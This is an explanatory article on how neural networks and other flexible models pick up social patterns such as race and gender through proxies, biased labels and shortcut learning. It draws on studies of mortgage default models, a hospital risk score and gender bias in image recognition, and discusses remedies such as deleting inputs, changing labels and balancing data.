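# Removing Correlated Social Patterns That Neural Networks Learn from Training Data

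## How a network learns social patterns nobody asked it to learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the network many examples, compares each output with the recorded answer, and adjusts the weights slightly so that later outputs come closer to the recorded answers. Banks, hospitals and employers use such networks to estimate who will repay a loan, which X-ray shows a disease and which applicant deserves an interview. Systems that generate text and images are trained in the same basic way.

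The records come from human societies, so they contain *social patterns*, which are regularities that reflect how groups of people live and how others treat and describe them. Neighbourhoods differ by race, occupations by sex, and grammar by region and class. A network trained to predict loan defaults will often learn some of these regularities too. Researchers have tried to remove them by deleting inputs, rebalancing data, altering the network's internals or instructing the finished system. The results vary greatly with the kind of pattern.

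Four terms recur throughout. The *target* is what the model should predict or produce, such as a diagnosis or an employee's ability. The *label* is the recorded value that stands for the target in the training data. The two can differ. For example, an employer who wants to predict ability may have only managers' ratings on file. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the decision should not be based on. A *proxy* is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, a postcode often carries information about race.

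### What lowers the error

Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. A common choice is squared error, under which a prediction of 3 against a label of 5 costs 4. Training lowers the average cost over the examples. Write x for everything the model receives about a person, Y for the label and r for the prediction. Among all people who share the same x, the average cost splits into two parts:

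average of (Y − r)² = variance of Y + (mean of Y − r)²

The variance measures how much labels differ among people with identical inputs, and no choice of r changes it. The other part is zero when r equals the mean label of those people. So the best possible predictor is the *conditional expectation*, E[Y | X = x], the expected label given all the inputs. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, compares it to a lookup table that lists, for a yes-or-no label, how often the answer is yes for each setting of the inputs.

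Suppose the model already receives X and is given another input, Z. The lowest achievable error falls by the average squared difference between E[Y | X, Z] and E[Y | X]. This reduction is positive whenever Z changes the expected label for some share of the population, and zero otherwise. The formula doesn't depend on the social meaning of Z, so it applies equally to income, postcode and first name.

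The textbook's example is a fictitious start-up that predicts income from DNA. Its model can do better than guessing even if no gene causes a high salary, because DNA carries information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States. A model that minimises error will therefore use ancestry even if nobody mentions it. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, classes the link between smoking and cancer as knowledge and the idea that girls like pink as a stereotype. It argues that this distinction comes from social norms, which a learning algorithm has no general way to detect.

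Language models use a different loss, but it is also lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the next word given the preceding words. Turkish has a gender-neutral pronoun, so a system that translates a Turkish sentence about a doctor or a nurse into English has to choose "he" or "she". According to *Introduction*, labour statistics and the habit in written English of using male pronouns when the gender is unknown together almost perfectly predicted which pronoun the system chose for dozens of occupations.

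### Weak cues add up

A neural network is a *flexible function approximator*, meaning a model that can fit almost any relation between inputs and outputs. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function, a network with enough internal units has some setting of its weights that approximates the function as closely as desired, though training may not find that setting. A linear model gives each input one fixed weight, whereas a network can also use combinations of inputs, including pairs that are informative only together. In mortgage data, this added flexibility alone shifts predicted default risk between racial groups, even when race is not an input.

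A large number of weak cues can be enough to predict a person's group, even without a flexible model. If 25 yes-or-no facts about a person each point to the correct one of two groups 60% of the time, and their errors are independent within each group, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time. With five facts the figure is 68%, and with 101 it is about 98%. Real cues overlap, so adding more of them improves accuracy more slowly. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. A visit to Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to identify anyone's gender, but a full history contains a great many visits that are weak cues like this one. In photographs, even the average colour can be a weak cue to gender.

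A network does this combining in layers, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, called a *representation* or embedding, for the next layer to process. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so researchers test what information they contain by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts an attribute, such as sex, from the representation. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network's output may not depend on it. A
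 failed probe shows only that a probe of that type could not find the information.

The usual score for probes and many medical classifiers is the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### A deleted column comes back

A hypothetical employer has two groups of employees, A and B, equal in size and skill. Managers' past ratings equal each employee's skill, plus a bonus of 0.5 for members of group A. The employer wants a model that predicts these ratings. It deletes the column that records the group, which leaves two inputs, the score on an accurate skill test and membership in a certain club. The club includes 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

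Because the groups are equal in size, 90% of club members come from group A and 10% of non-members do. The expected ratings follow directly:

- for a member, skill + 0.5 × 0.9 = skill + 0.45
- for a non-member, skill + 0.5 × 0.1 = skill + 0.05

The difference is 0.4, so the linear model with the lowest squared error predicts 0.05 + skill + 0.4 × membership. Although the club has no effect on skill or on the managers' ratings, membership gets four fifths of the weight that the group column would have had. A deep network with the same inputs would learn the same formula if training succeeded, because the conditional expectation is linear here.

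| Group | Club member | Share of employees | Bonus in past ratings | Bonus in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 45% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A | no | 5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | yes | 5% | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | no | 45% | 0 | 0.05 |

On average, group A now receives 0.41 and group B 0.09, so 0.32 of the original gap of 0.5 remains after the deletion. More data would not shrink it, because the proxy's weight would still be 0.4 with an unlimited sample, and adding more proxies would widen it. A proxy that matches the group a fraction q of the time gets a weight of 0.5 × (2q − 1), so the vote of 25 weak cues from above would get about 0.35 on its own, and a perfect proxy would restore the full gap of 0.5.

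Ordinary testing makes the model that uses the club look better. On ratings held back from training, its mean squared error is 0.0225, compared with 0.0625 for a model that uses only skill and adds the average bonus of 0.25 to everyone. Measured against skill, which is the actual target, the skill-only model is better. It has no error apart from that constant, while using the club adds an error of 0.04.

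*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case at Amazon. The company developed a hiring tool using past human decisions, and the tool favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges.

### Several rules fit the same data

In the club example, the model must use the proxy to reach the lowest error. Often a model doesn't have to, because several rules fit the data equally well.

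Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could solve the task using shape, size or position, and testing it on new pictures from the same source could not show which one it used. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position. They call such a rule a *shortcut*, meaning one that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on other data. Which other data the rule should work on depends on what people intended, and the training data did not contain that information. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters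 across the whole image, would not have learned this shortcut.

The general name for this problem is *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good test scores. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes details like the starting weights. The models scored about equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests, which included comparisons between subgroups of people. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The models did not all show the same flaw, which suggests that the data had not forced them to learn a single flawed rule.

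That distinction affects how much accuracy a developer loses by removing a pattern. D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from structural failure, in which the most accurate model must use the unwanted cue. When a problem is underspecified, several rules fit the data equally well, so a developer can in principle steer training towards a better one without losing accuracy. In the club example, any such steering raises the measured error, because error is measured against the biased ratings.

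Training also tends towards rules that are easy to learn, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. An early experiment, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), gave a network an easy cue and a hard cue to the same label. The easy cue could be read directly from the input. The hard cue was a parity, which depends on a combination of inputs and correlates with none of them individually. Although the hard cue had a predictivity (how reliably a cue indicates the label) of 0.9, the network relied more on the easy cue once the easy cue's predictivity reached 0.8. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and Fel, 2023) describes a network's use of a cue as depending on both the cue's predictivity and its *availability*, or how easily the network can extract it from the input.

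In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain where availability comes from using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a training step on one example changes the output for another. In very wide networks, this kernel splits learning into separate patterns. The error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ is a number specific to the pattern, so patterns with a larger λ are learned faster. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that when examples fall into clusters, the patterns tied to the biggest clusters have the largest λ, so the network learns a shortcut first if most examples share it.

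The proof shows that the other patterns do not catch up with longer training. In the simplest case, with clusters at right angles to each other and centres at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster holding a share π of the data ends up with a weight of size π / (s + π), where s is the average scatter within clusters. With s at 0.25, a cluster with 95% of the data gets 0.79 and one with 5% gets 0.17. The weights even out only when the scatter is close to zero. The proof covers linear networks, but Lim and colleagues' measurements on ResNet-18, a standard image network, agree with it. On real images, the shortcuts were less predictive than the intended cues but more available.

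Networks rely on easy cues partly because, once such a cue has lowered the loss on most examples, little error remains to drive the learning of anything harder. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this effect, called "gradient starvation", to explain why image networks trained on textures often relied on a few coarse, low-frequency components although the many fine ones predicted better. But examples that contradict the shortcut keep their large errors, so their relative pull on the weights grows as the errors on other examples shrink. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that in capable models this pull can become strong enough to overcome the simplicity bias. This requires counter-examples in the data, which may be scarce for social patterns.

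The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. Every candidate rule has a total cost:

bits to describe the rule + N × wasted bits per label

where N is the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 2,500 examples, and the better rule is cheaper after that. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits to which they had added misleading colours and small watermarks. Across all their set-ups, the dataset sizes at which networks should have switched cues and the sizes at which they did correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, where the theory has them jump. The theory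 also assumes that rival rules use entirely separate cues, which real inputs rarely allow.

### How the pattern relates to the target

So far we have described social patterns only as unwanted. What a remedy can achieve depends on how the pattern relates to the target, so we consider three cases separately.

**The pattern is irrelevant to the target.** In this case, the social pattern adds nothing useful once the model has the permitted inputs. For example, one task uses CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, to train a model to predict whether a person is blonde. Most of the blonde people in the collection are women, so signs of gender correlate with the label, but the hair alone is enough to make the prediction.

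Networks can learn such a pattern even though the conditional expectation ignores it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) explain why in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They split each input into a core part, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core with an unrelated one and check whether the output still correlates with the original label. Plain linear regression with enough data shows no reliance on average. Reliance appears when practitioners add regularisation, a penalty on large weights that usually improves predictions on new data. The penalty applies to squared weights, so replacing one weight of 1 with two weights of 0.5 on closely correlated inputs halves it. Regularisation therefore shifts some of the weight from the core part to the spurious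 part.

Bombari and Mondelli then prove, under certain conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance is above zero and rises with the penalty. Tuning for accuracy therefore leaves the model relying partly on the irrelevant pattern. Leaving out the penalty does not prevent this in a large network. They show that a simplified model with far more weights than examples behaves like a regularised linear one even when its explicit penalty is zero, and a two-layer network they trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also kept its reliance. Even so, this is the most promising situation for removal, since the model loses nothing it needs to predict the target.

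**The pattern is partly informative about the target.** *Introduction* gives the example of the age at which a job applicant began to program. This age correlates with gender because of stereotypes about who programs, but it also indicates how much experience the applicant has, which is relevant to a programming job. Deleting it removes the information about experience along with the information about gender. *Classification* notes that the right medication can depend on race when race correlates with underlying causes, and that making the choice of medication independent of race can harm the patient. The *base rate*, meaning how often the target occurs in a group, may also differ between groups. Group membership then helps predict the target unless the other inputs already account for the difference.

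More data can make a model rely more heavily on this kind of pattern. In the digit experiments by Marty and colleagues, data came from several "environments", each with its own relation between cues and labels and its own set of watermark designs. A network that learned the designs could work out the environment and predict better, but learning them took many examples. Reliance on the shape of the digit, which holds in every environment, was highest at medium dataset sizes. With more data, the network shifted to relying on the watermarks. A social group can act as an environment wherever inputs relate to labels differently from group to group. The experiment used artificial images and involved no people, so it supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show much about how much data would trigger it in a lending or hospital model.

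**The pattern is built into the label.** The biased ratings in the club example are one case. Among real labels, *Introduction* lists performance reviews, which reflect managers' prejudices, and arrests, which stand in for crime because nobody can record who actually committed each crime. It also describes a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied a predictive policing algorithm to police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed drug policing at Black residents at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. The algorithm did not explicitly take demographics into account, but the difference was already in the records of where police had found drug crime before.

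With such labels, a model can score higher on a test by copying the prejudice more closely, and comparing its predictions with the labels won't reveal this. Detecting the problem requires a separate measurement of the target, such as the skill test in the example or a survey of drug use. These situations can also occur together. For example, a model might predict performance reviews from the age at which people began to program. That age is partly informative, but the reviews may reflect managers' views of women who program, and fixing either problem leaves the other in place.

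## Leaving race out of the inputs: mortgage models and a hospital risk score

The oldest remedy for an unwanted social pattern is to delete the protected attribute from the inputs. Computer scientists call this *fairness through unawareness*, or fairness through blindness, and employers who anonymise résumés apply the same idea. It takes almost no effort, and a lender can easily show a regulator that its model never received race. It also fits part of American credit law. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019) explains that the law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, in which a lender directly considers a forbidden characteristic when setting a price, from *disparate impact*, in which neutral-looking conduct has a discriminatory effect. A lender that deletes race avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but its model can still have a disparate impact.

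The usual explanation is *redundant encoding*, which means that other inputs contain the deleted information, as club membership did for the employer's model. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe this kind of discrimination as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. In one of their examples, deleting a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile almost certainly doesn't hide that he is gay, because an informal study had already predicted whether men were gay from the preferences of their male friends. An advertiser can discriminate through such an encoding without knowing it exists.

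The practice is older than machine learning. In *redlining*, banks refused or limited services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of colour. Dwork and colleagues point out that a lender can discriminate against a group by cutting off any segment of the population where the group is overrepresented, even if it isn't a majority there.

A stricter remedy would also delete the proxies, along with any relevant information they carry. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, notes that there is no obvious rule for deciding when a factor is too strongly correlated with a protected attribute, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it anyway.

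Real records sometimes reveal less about race than the theory suggests. Cheng's *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* examined the health records of more than 7.7 million patients. Names and locations carried information about race, but adding the rest of the health record contributed little more, and the predictions of race stayed noisy. This is good evidence against the idea that any sufficiently large set of inputs identifies race almost perfectly. It doesn't make unawareness sufficient, though, because a model gives even a noisy proxy some weight, as in the club example.

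### Mortgages: unequal effects without guessing race

In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if US mortgage lenders replaced their traditional statistics with machine learning. They used about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013 to predict which borrowers would default. These lenders have to report applicants' race, so the researchers could leave race out of a model and still compare its predictions across racial groups.

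The traditional model was a logistic regression, or logit, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each input x has one fixed weight b, so a given rise in debt always shifts the left-hand side by the same amount, whatever the borrower's income. The main alternative was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. A tree might use income only for borrowers with high debts, for example. The forest can therefore fit curves, thresholds and combinations of inputs that the logit misses. The researchers also tried XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

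A borrower "wins" from the switch if the forest predicts a lower risk of default than the logit did. According to *Predictably unequal*, a summary of the study by the Stone Centre, which researches inequality, about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers won, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. These were a hypothetical lender's predictions, so no actual loans changed.

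The difference has two possible explanations. The forest may have reconstructed race from the permitted inputs, which Fuster and colleagues call *triangulation*. Or it may have fitted the real relation between the inputs and default more closely, which they call *flexibility*. The reason flexibility would affect racial groups differently is less obvious, so an invented example may help.

Suppose a lender has 1,200 borrowers in each of two groups, A and B. A borrower's chance of default depends only on their debt, not their group. The traditional model can only fit a straight line.

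| Debt | Borrowers in A | Borrowers in B | True default rate | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 300 | 500 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| medium | 600 | 200 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| high | 300 | 500 | 8% | 7% | 8% |

The line overstates the risk for borrowers with medium debt and understates it for those with low or high debt. The flexible model corrects this, which lowers the predicted risk for half of group A but only a sixth of group B. The average prediction was 4% for both groups under the line, and is 3.5% for A and 4.5% for B under the flexible model. The flexible model did not infer anyone's group, and doing so would not improve its predictions, because race adds no information about risk once debt is known. Deleting race, or even every proxy for race except debt, would not change these numbers.

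To find out which explanation fits the mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues also trained the models with race as an input. If the forest had improved on the logit mainly by reconstructing race, then giving race to the logit directly should have produced much of the same improvement, but it produced very little. They attribute at most about 8% of the gain in predictive accuracy to triangulation and the rest to flexibility. They also built a model of competing lenders to see how the new predictions would affect interest rates. In this model, machine learning widened the gaps in rates between groups, again mostly through flexibility, but it also allowed some disadvantaged borrowers to get a mortgage who otherwise would not have.

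So redundant encoding, the standard objection to unawareness, explains only a small part of what happened in this case. The rule mostly kept the model from using race, but the groups' predicted risks still moved apart. A lender who wants to prevent that must accept a less accurate model or set some condition on the outcomes. The less accurate model also harms some people. In the table, the straight line overstates the risk of 200 people in group B with medium debts.

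Unlike a neural network, a random forest has no layers and doesn't learn by gradually adjusting weights, so the figures of 65% and 50% are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a network. But the mechanism requires only a flexible function approximator, and a neural network is one too. Any model that learned the true default rates in the table would make the predictions in the last column.

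### A hospital score that predicted the wrong thing

Hospitals in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that did not take race as an input.

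They worked with a large academic hospital and compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using data from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. A score above the 97th percentile meant automatic selection for the programme, and a score above the 55th meant that the patient's doctor was asked to consider it. The researchers then checked the scores against the patients' actual health, which they took from diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs. Write R for the score and H for health. An unbiased score should satisfy

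E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score should be equally ill on average, but Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

This happened because the developers wanted to predict who needed care but trained the algorithm on a different label, how much a patient's care would cost. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them at the same level of illness. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 58% more active illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They went to the emergency room almost twice as often but had fewer outpatient visits.

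The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed an audit that compared its predictions with its labels. If patients with equal scores cost the same, the 4.8 and 3.8 conditions at the cut-off imply that spending per condition was about a fifth lower for Black patients.

To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap. They took the healthiest White patient above the cut-off and the sickest Black patient below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until no such pair remained. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

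The 46.5% describes an ideal, since a real model has to predict how ill each patient will be. For a practical remedy, the researchers trained new models on the same inputs but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In the terms of the previous section, changing the label replaced E[cost | X] with E[illness | X].

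Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the company that made the algorithm confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. The company then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure according to Chicago Booth Review, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Either figure is unusually large for a change that required no new patient data or new kind of model.

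The new label is still a proxy. A doctor has to diagnose a chronic condition before it appears in the records, so patients who rarely see a doctor probably look healthier than they are. The label also doesn't measure how much each patient would benefit from the programme, which is what the hospital ultimately wants to know. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. To measure the benefit directly, they would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the extra care.

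Developers may not need much data to spot a poor label, provided someone has thought of alternatives and collected them for comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested *AEquity*, a method that measures how easily a model can learn a given label for different groups, on this same problem. The researchers drew 1,024 records, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. They compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, and the sample was enough to identify the least biased one.

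### What deleting inputs can do about a bad label

In the mortgage study, the social pattern enters through the inputs, because groups differ in their debts and incomes, which help to predict default. The hospital model instead learns the pattern from its label, the cost of care, and cleaning the inputs doesn't change what the model is trained to predict. If the developers had removed everything that hinted at race and kept only a list of diagnoses, training would still have weighted each diagnosis by what it usually costs, so an illness common among undertreated patients would have counted for too little.

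But deleting an input can sometimes limit the damage. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examined the common advice to give a model all the data available. The advice is generally sound when the label is accurate or differs from the target only by independent random noise. But if the label is systematically biased, an extra input can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the target.

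Their main example is a court that wants to know who will commit another crime but can only train a model on arrests. Consider two people with three past arrests each. One lives where the police detect 30% of offences, the other where they detect 10%, so their records suggest about 10 and 30 past offences. Assume that each person's future offending will lie halfway between their own past and a general average of 20. The expected figures are then:

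- heavily policed area: 15 offences and 4.5 arrests
- lightly policed area: 25 offences and 2.5 arrests

A model that uses the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, who will commit fewer crimes. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which is also wrong but at least doesn't rank them in the wrong order.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for models that are linear in the input in question. Leaving the input out improves predictions of the target if, once the other inputs are taken into account, its relation to the label and its relation to the target have opposite signs. The same is true if the input then has no relation to the target, as with the club.

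The rule is hard to apply because developers can learn from the data only how an input relates to the label. The researchers had records of 25,918 felony arrests from an American county, with later rearrests, but no record of who had actually offended again. They had to simulate reoffending under a range of assumptions, and whether to include the neighbourhood depended on which assumption was right. A developer in this position needs a theory of how the label came about, which more arrest records would not supply.

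### Keeping the column to measure the gap

The researchers in both main studies could find the disparities only because the mortgage lenders and the hospital kept race in their files, even though their models did not use it. The most practical objection to unawareness is that an organisation with no data on race cannot measure a racial gap or check whether a correction has closed it.

Regulators who lack the data often estimate race instead. A standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and address:

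P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. Suppose also that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans live in a certain neighbourhood. The method multiplies 40% by 3 for Black people and 60% by 1 for White people. The results, 1.2 and 0.6, are in a ratio of 2 to 1, so the method gives a person with that surname and address a two-thirds chance of being Black.

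Errors in these guesses mix the groups and make disparities look smaller. Say lenders approve 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If a quarter of the people classified as Black are actually White, and a tenth of those classified as White are actually Black, the measured rates will be about 58% and 45%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 13. In small-business lending, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, by Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, found that BISG understated racial disparities in approval rates by 43%. It also concluded that regulation based on self-identified race would increase lending to Black borrowers.

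The law partly answers the objection by distinguishing between using an attribute in decisions and holding it for testing. American mortgage lenders, for example, must report applicants' race but may not base a decision on it. European privacy law generally restricts the processing of data on race, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

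Measurement also helps only if someone acts on the results. Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025) reports that federal regulators have scaled back fair-lending enforcement under the Trump administration, while private plaintiffs continue to sue using public mortgage data. One such case, against Wells Fargo, followed a 2022 Bloomberg article alleging that the bank approved a lower share of refinancing applications from Black applicants than from White ones. Cornerstone Research, a litigation consultancy, argues that the public data can only indicate possible discrimination and that confirming it requires manually reviewing loan files.

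Correcting a gap raises more legal difficulties than measuring it. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, trace these difficulties to a conflict between two theories of the purpose of anti-discrimination law. Under *anticlassification*, the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or sex at all. Under *antisubordination*, it should reduce the disadvantages of groups that society has held back, which may require considering who belongs to them. Unawareness, or leaving race out of the inputs, follows from anticlassification but does little to reduce those disadvantages.

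Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar, considers blocking attributes ineffective and proposes that developers instead modify the training data so that the resulting model has no disparate impact. Developers typically need the protected attribute to prepare the data this way, but the finished model doesn't have to receive it when assessing an applicant.

Dwork and colleagues go further and make awareness part of the definition of fairness. In their scheme, a regulator or civil rights organisation publishes a measure of distance between people, from 0 to 1, for a particular task. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1. Redlining would break this rule whenever similar applicants lived on opposite sides of the line. Choosing the distance is the hard part, and comparing people from different groups may take human judgement and knowledge of those groups.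 If a hospital had based the distance on past spending, it would have treated a Black patient with five chronic conditions as nearly the same as a White patient with four.

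## Photographs: balancing the data and hiding the person

Developers can delete the column for sex from a table, but a network that names the objects or activities in a photograph receives only pixels, some of which show the person. Researchers have therefore tried choosing training photographs so that each object appears equally often with men and with women. They have also tried covering up the people in the photographs.

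Most of the tests use COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object, or imSitu, whose photographs are labelled with an activity such as cooking. "Gender" in these studies means whether captions or annotators describe a person as a man or a woman, since nobody asked the people in the photographs.

### Models that exaggerate their data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to name the activity in an imSitu photograph and the person doing it. In the training data, 33% of the cooks were men. On new photographs with a similar mix, the model said the cook was a man only 16% of the time. Researchers call this *bias amplification*. To measure it, Zhao and colleagues calculated, for each activity or object,

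share of men = photographs with a man / photographs with a man or a woman

and compared the share in the training labels with the share in the predictions. On average, the more common gender gained 5.0 percentage points in imSitu and 3.6 in COCO.

This is consistent with the earlier point that training pushes predicted probabilities towards the true frequencies, because this model has to give a single answer for each photograph. Suppose 67 of 100 cooks are women, and the person's gender is clear in half of the photographs. In the other half, the best single guess is always "woman", so the model reports only 16 or 17 men. Nobody measured how many photographs were unclear, so the close match with the real figure is partly luck.

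Zhao and colleagues corrected the predictions after the model had made them, adjusting the scores for a whole batch of photographs until the gender ratio for each activity was close to the training ratio. This cut average amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO with almost no loss of accuracy, but the share of male cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. A perfect correction would have raised it to 33%, the share in the training data. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification only returns a model to the level of bias in its data.

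Models can weaken a correlation in their training data as well as amplify it. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups by inverting some images, which let them set the exact correlation between group and object label. Networks amplified partial correlations, most strongly early in training. When the researchers made inversion the label and the object the group, the networks weakened the correlation early in training.

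In another experiment, each image was a blend of two pictures, one showing the target and the other the group. The networks amplified the correlation when the group was clearly easier to see than the target, and weakened it when the group was faint. This fits the earlier finding that networks tend to rely on cues that are easy to extract. It may also explain amplification in ordinary photographs, where a person is often easier to recognise than a fork or a spoon.

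For models trained on web data, much of the bias follows the counts in the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label about 200 million people in a large collection of captioned web images. For more than 2,000 words, such as occupations, they counted how often each appeared with pictures of women and of men. They then measured how strongly each word was associated with each gender in CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit to the counts explained 60–70% of the variation in the models' associations. That doesn't rule out amplification, because a model that exaggerated every association by the same factor would fit a straight line just as well.

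### Balancing what the labels record

*Balancing* means selecting photographs so that, for every label y,

1/α < (photographs of men with y) / (photographs of women with y) < α

With α = 3, neither gender may appear with an object more than three times as often as the other. With α = 1, both must appear with it equally often, which researchers can only approximate in COCO because one photograph contains several objects.

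Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether this works. They trained a second network, the "attacker", to guess a person's gender without seeing the photograph. *Dataset leakage* is the attacker's accuracy when it receives the correct labels, such as "handbag, bench". *Model leakage* is its accuracy when it receives the model's outputs for those labels. Random guessing gives 50% in both cases.

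A model that makes random mistakes leaks less than the correct labels do, so the researchers randomly changed correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's predictions. They defined amplification as the model's leakage minus the leakage from these altered labels.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
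| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Adjusted dataset leakage | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Recognition score (0–100) | 58.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but much less from the models' outputs. Model leakage fell by about 7 points on COCO and by only 2 on imSitu. The recognition score also dropped, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the smaller training set.

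Some of the measured amplification may come from the format of the attacker's inputs. The attacker received yes-or-no labels from the dataset but finely graded scores from the model, and graded scores can carry more information. This difference can't explain why model leakage stayed so high after balancing, however, because the model's outputs had the same format before and after.

Wang and colleagues explain that developers can only balance what somebody has labelled. Suppose the training photographs show equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children, whom nobody labelled, often appear in these photographs too. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across all photographs, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

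Balancing can also miss combinations of labelled objects. For example, dogs and pizzas might each appear in half of the men's photographs and half of the women's. If every man's photograph contains both or neither, and every woman's contains exactly one, then each object is balanced but the combination still reveals the person's gender every time.

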